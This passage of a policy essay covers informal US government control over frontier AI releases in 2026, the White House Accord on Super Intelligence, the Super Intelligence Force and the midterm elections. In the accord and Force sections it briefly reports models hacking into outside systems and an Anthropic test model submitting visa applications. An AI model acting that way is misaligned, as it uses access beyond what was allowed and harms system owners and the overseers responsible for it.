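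He also called the June 12 letter a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The letter contradicted the impression Trump gave on June 2, but probably not the section's text, since Commerce seems to have relied on export law rather than the order.

Conner's main concern was abuse. He said the administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. It could also approve a favored company's model while delaying a rival's, or demand changes to what a model may say as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

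The strongest evidence for his view is GPT-5.6. The company asked to launch the model, officials told it to wait, and the company launched it when they agreed. There is little other evidence. The well-documented cases involve two companies over about a month, and nobody outside the process knows whether officials have treated later models the same way.

Rozenshtein thought the episode raised the question of whether the country should have a licensing regime, though he did not say it already had one. He described the June letter as "standardless" and based on disputed facts. If Washington was going to switch frontier models on and off, he wanted Congress to write "meaningful standards and a defined process."

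The letter was awkward for Anthropic because Amodei had written in an essay that June, only days before it arrived, that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks. But he wanted them to act on third-party assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The administration used the power he had asked for without meeting either condition. His position was consistent, although his opponents could fairly reply that he should have expected an administration to use such a power badly.

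According to a Just Security article, people who called the June order a turn toward regulation had misread it. In this view, Trump governs by controlling access to things companies need, such as markets, grants and information, and makes deals with insiders. The largest AI companies might welcome this, since it would brand them as trusted partners and make it harder for newcomers to catch up. The secrecy of the framework fits this theory. The delay of GPT-5.6 fits it less well, because OpenAI openly called it bad news. The June 12 letter, which came after the article, suggests that even a leading company can't count on being an insider.

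This arrangement is in some ways worse for developers than a licensing system. A licence applicant usually knows what to submit and what standard to meet, and can contest a refusal, whereas OpenAI in June 2026 knew only that officials wanted it to wait. The arrangement also protects the public less than licensing would, because a dangerous model reaches the market unless someone in the government notices it in time and decides to act.

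### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had hacked into outside systems. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

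The companies and the government set dates on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for its internal controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

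The accord resembles in form the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in July 2023. It improves on them on one point that critics raised then, by requiring each company to hire an outside auditor. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and nothing announced on December 3 requires the auditor to publish its findings.

The accord is voluntary, which fits the administration's 2025 position, but its subject departs from that position. The White House now wants companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models and ensure that they do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Neither Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre nor Lutnick's list of tasks for the renamed AI Safety Institute had covered models that act on their own, the risk at the center of the administration's late 2026 agreement with the industry.

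### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael is a vice chair. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force is separate from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which handles court cases, although news reports often call both a task force.

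The Force adopted its charter on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

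Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

In January 2025, Trump ended Biden's federal reporting requirement for frontier developers, which covered planned training runs and had published thresholds and a legal basis that critics could attack. Twenty-one months later, Trump's officials were demanding reports again, this time about incidents. They cited no law that obliges companies to file the reports, and Michael's demand relies instead on companies' fear of what happens if they stay silent.

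On November 4, Michael promised that "in the next week or two" the Force would publish all the laws and regulations that already apply to American AI companies. He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. No news outlet seems to have reported by December 4, more than two weeks after the latest date he gave, that the Force had published them.

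The promise fits the 2025 position, since the White House had always preferred existing laws to new ones. A complete list could even weaken Michael's case. It would include general laws on fraud, hacking and exports, and the state laws on frontier models that the administration wants to override, but no federal law requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

On December 3, the Justice Department published related guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. Officials stressed real-time monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI agents may do, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance creates no new offence, but if prosecutors are already investigating a company, the quality of its compliance program may count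 for or against it.

### The Democratic midterm wins

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the result at 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. We can't infer from this which policy they wanted, since a voter angry about a nearby data center may have no view on testing frontier models.

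The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, could replace the administration's informal control with a law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats would need four Republican senators to get a bill past a filibuster, and he thinks they could probably find them. Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have all pushed for action on AI.

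If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Even with every Democrat, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very difficult unless they weaken the bill. They could also attach AI provisions to a bill that Trump can't easily refuse, such as a government funding bill.

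From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Conner has already urged the next Congress to examine the Anthropic controls and the GPT-5.6 delay if the current one won't. The unpublished framework is an obvious target. The administration could resist, but it would have to explain why senators may not read the framework when it has shared it with the companies the framework covers.
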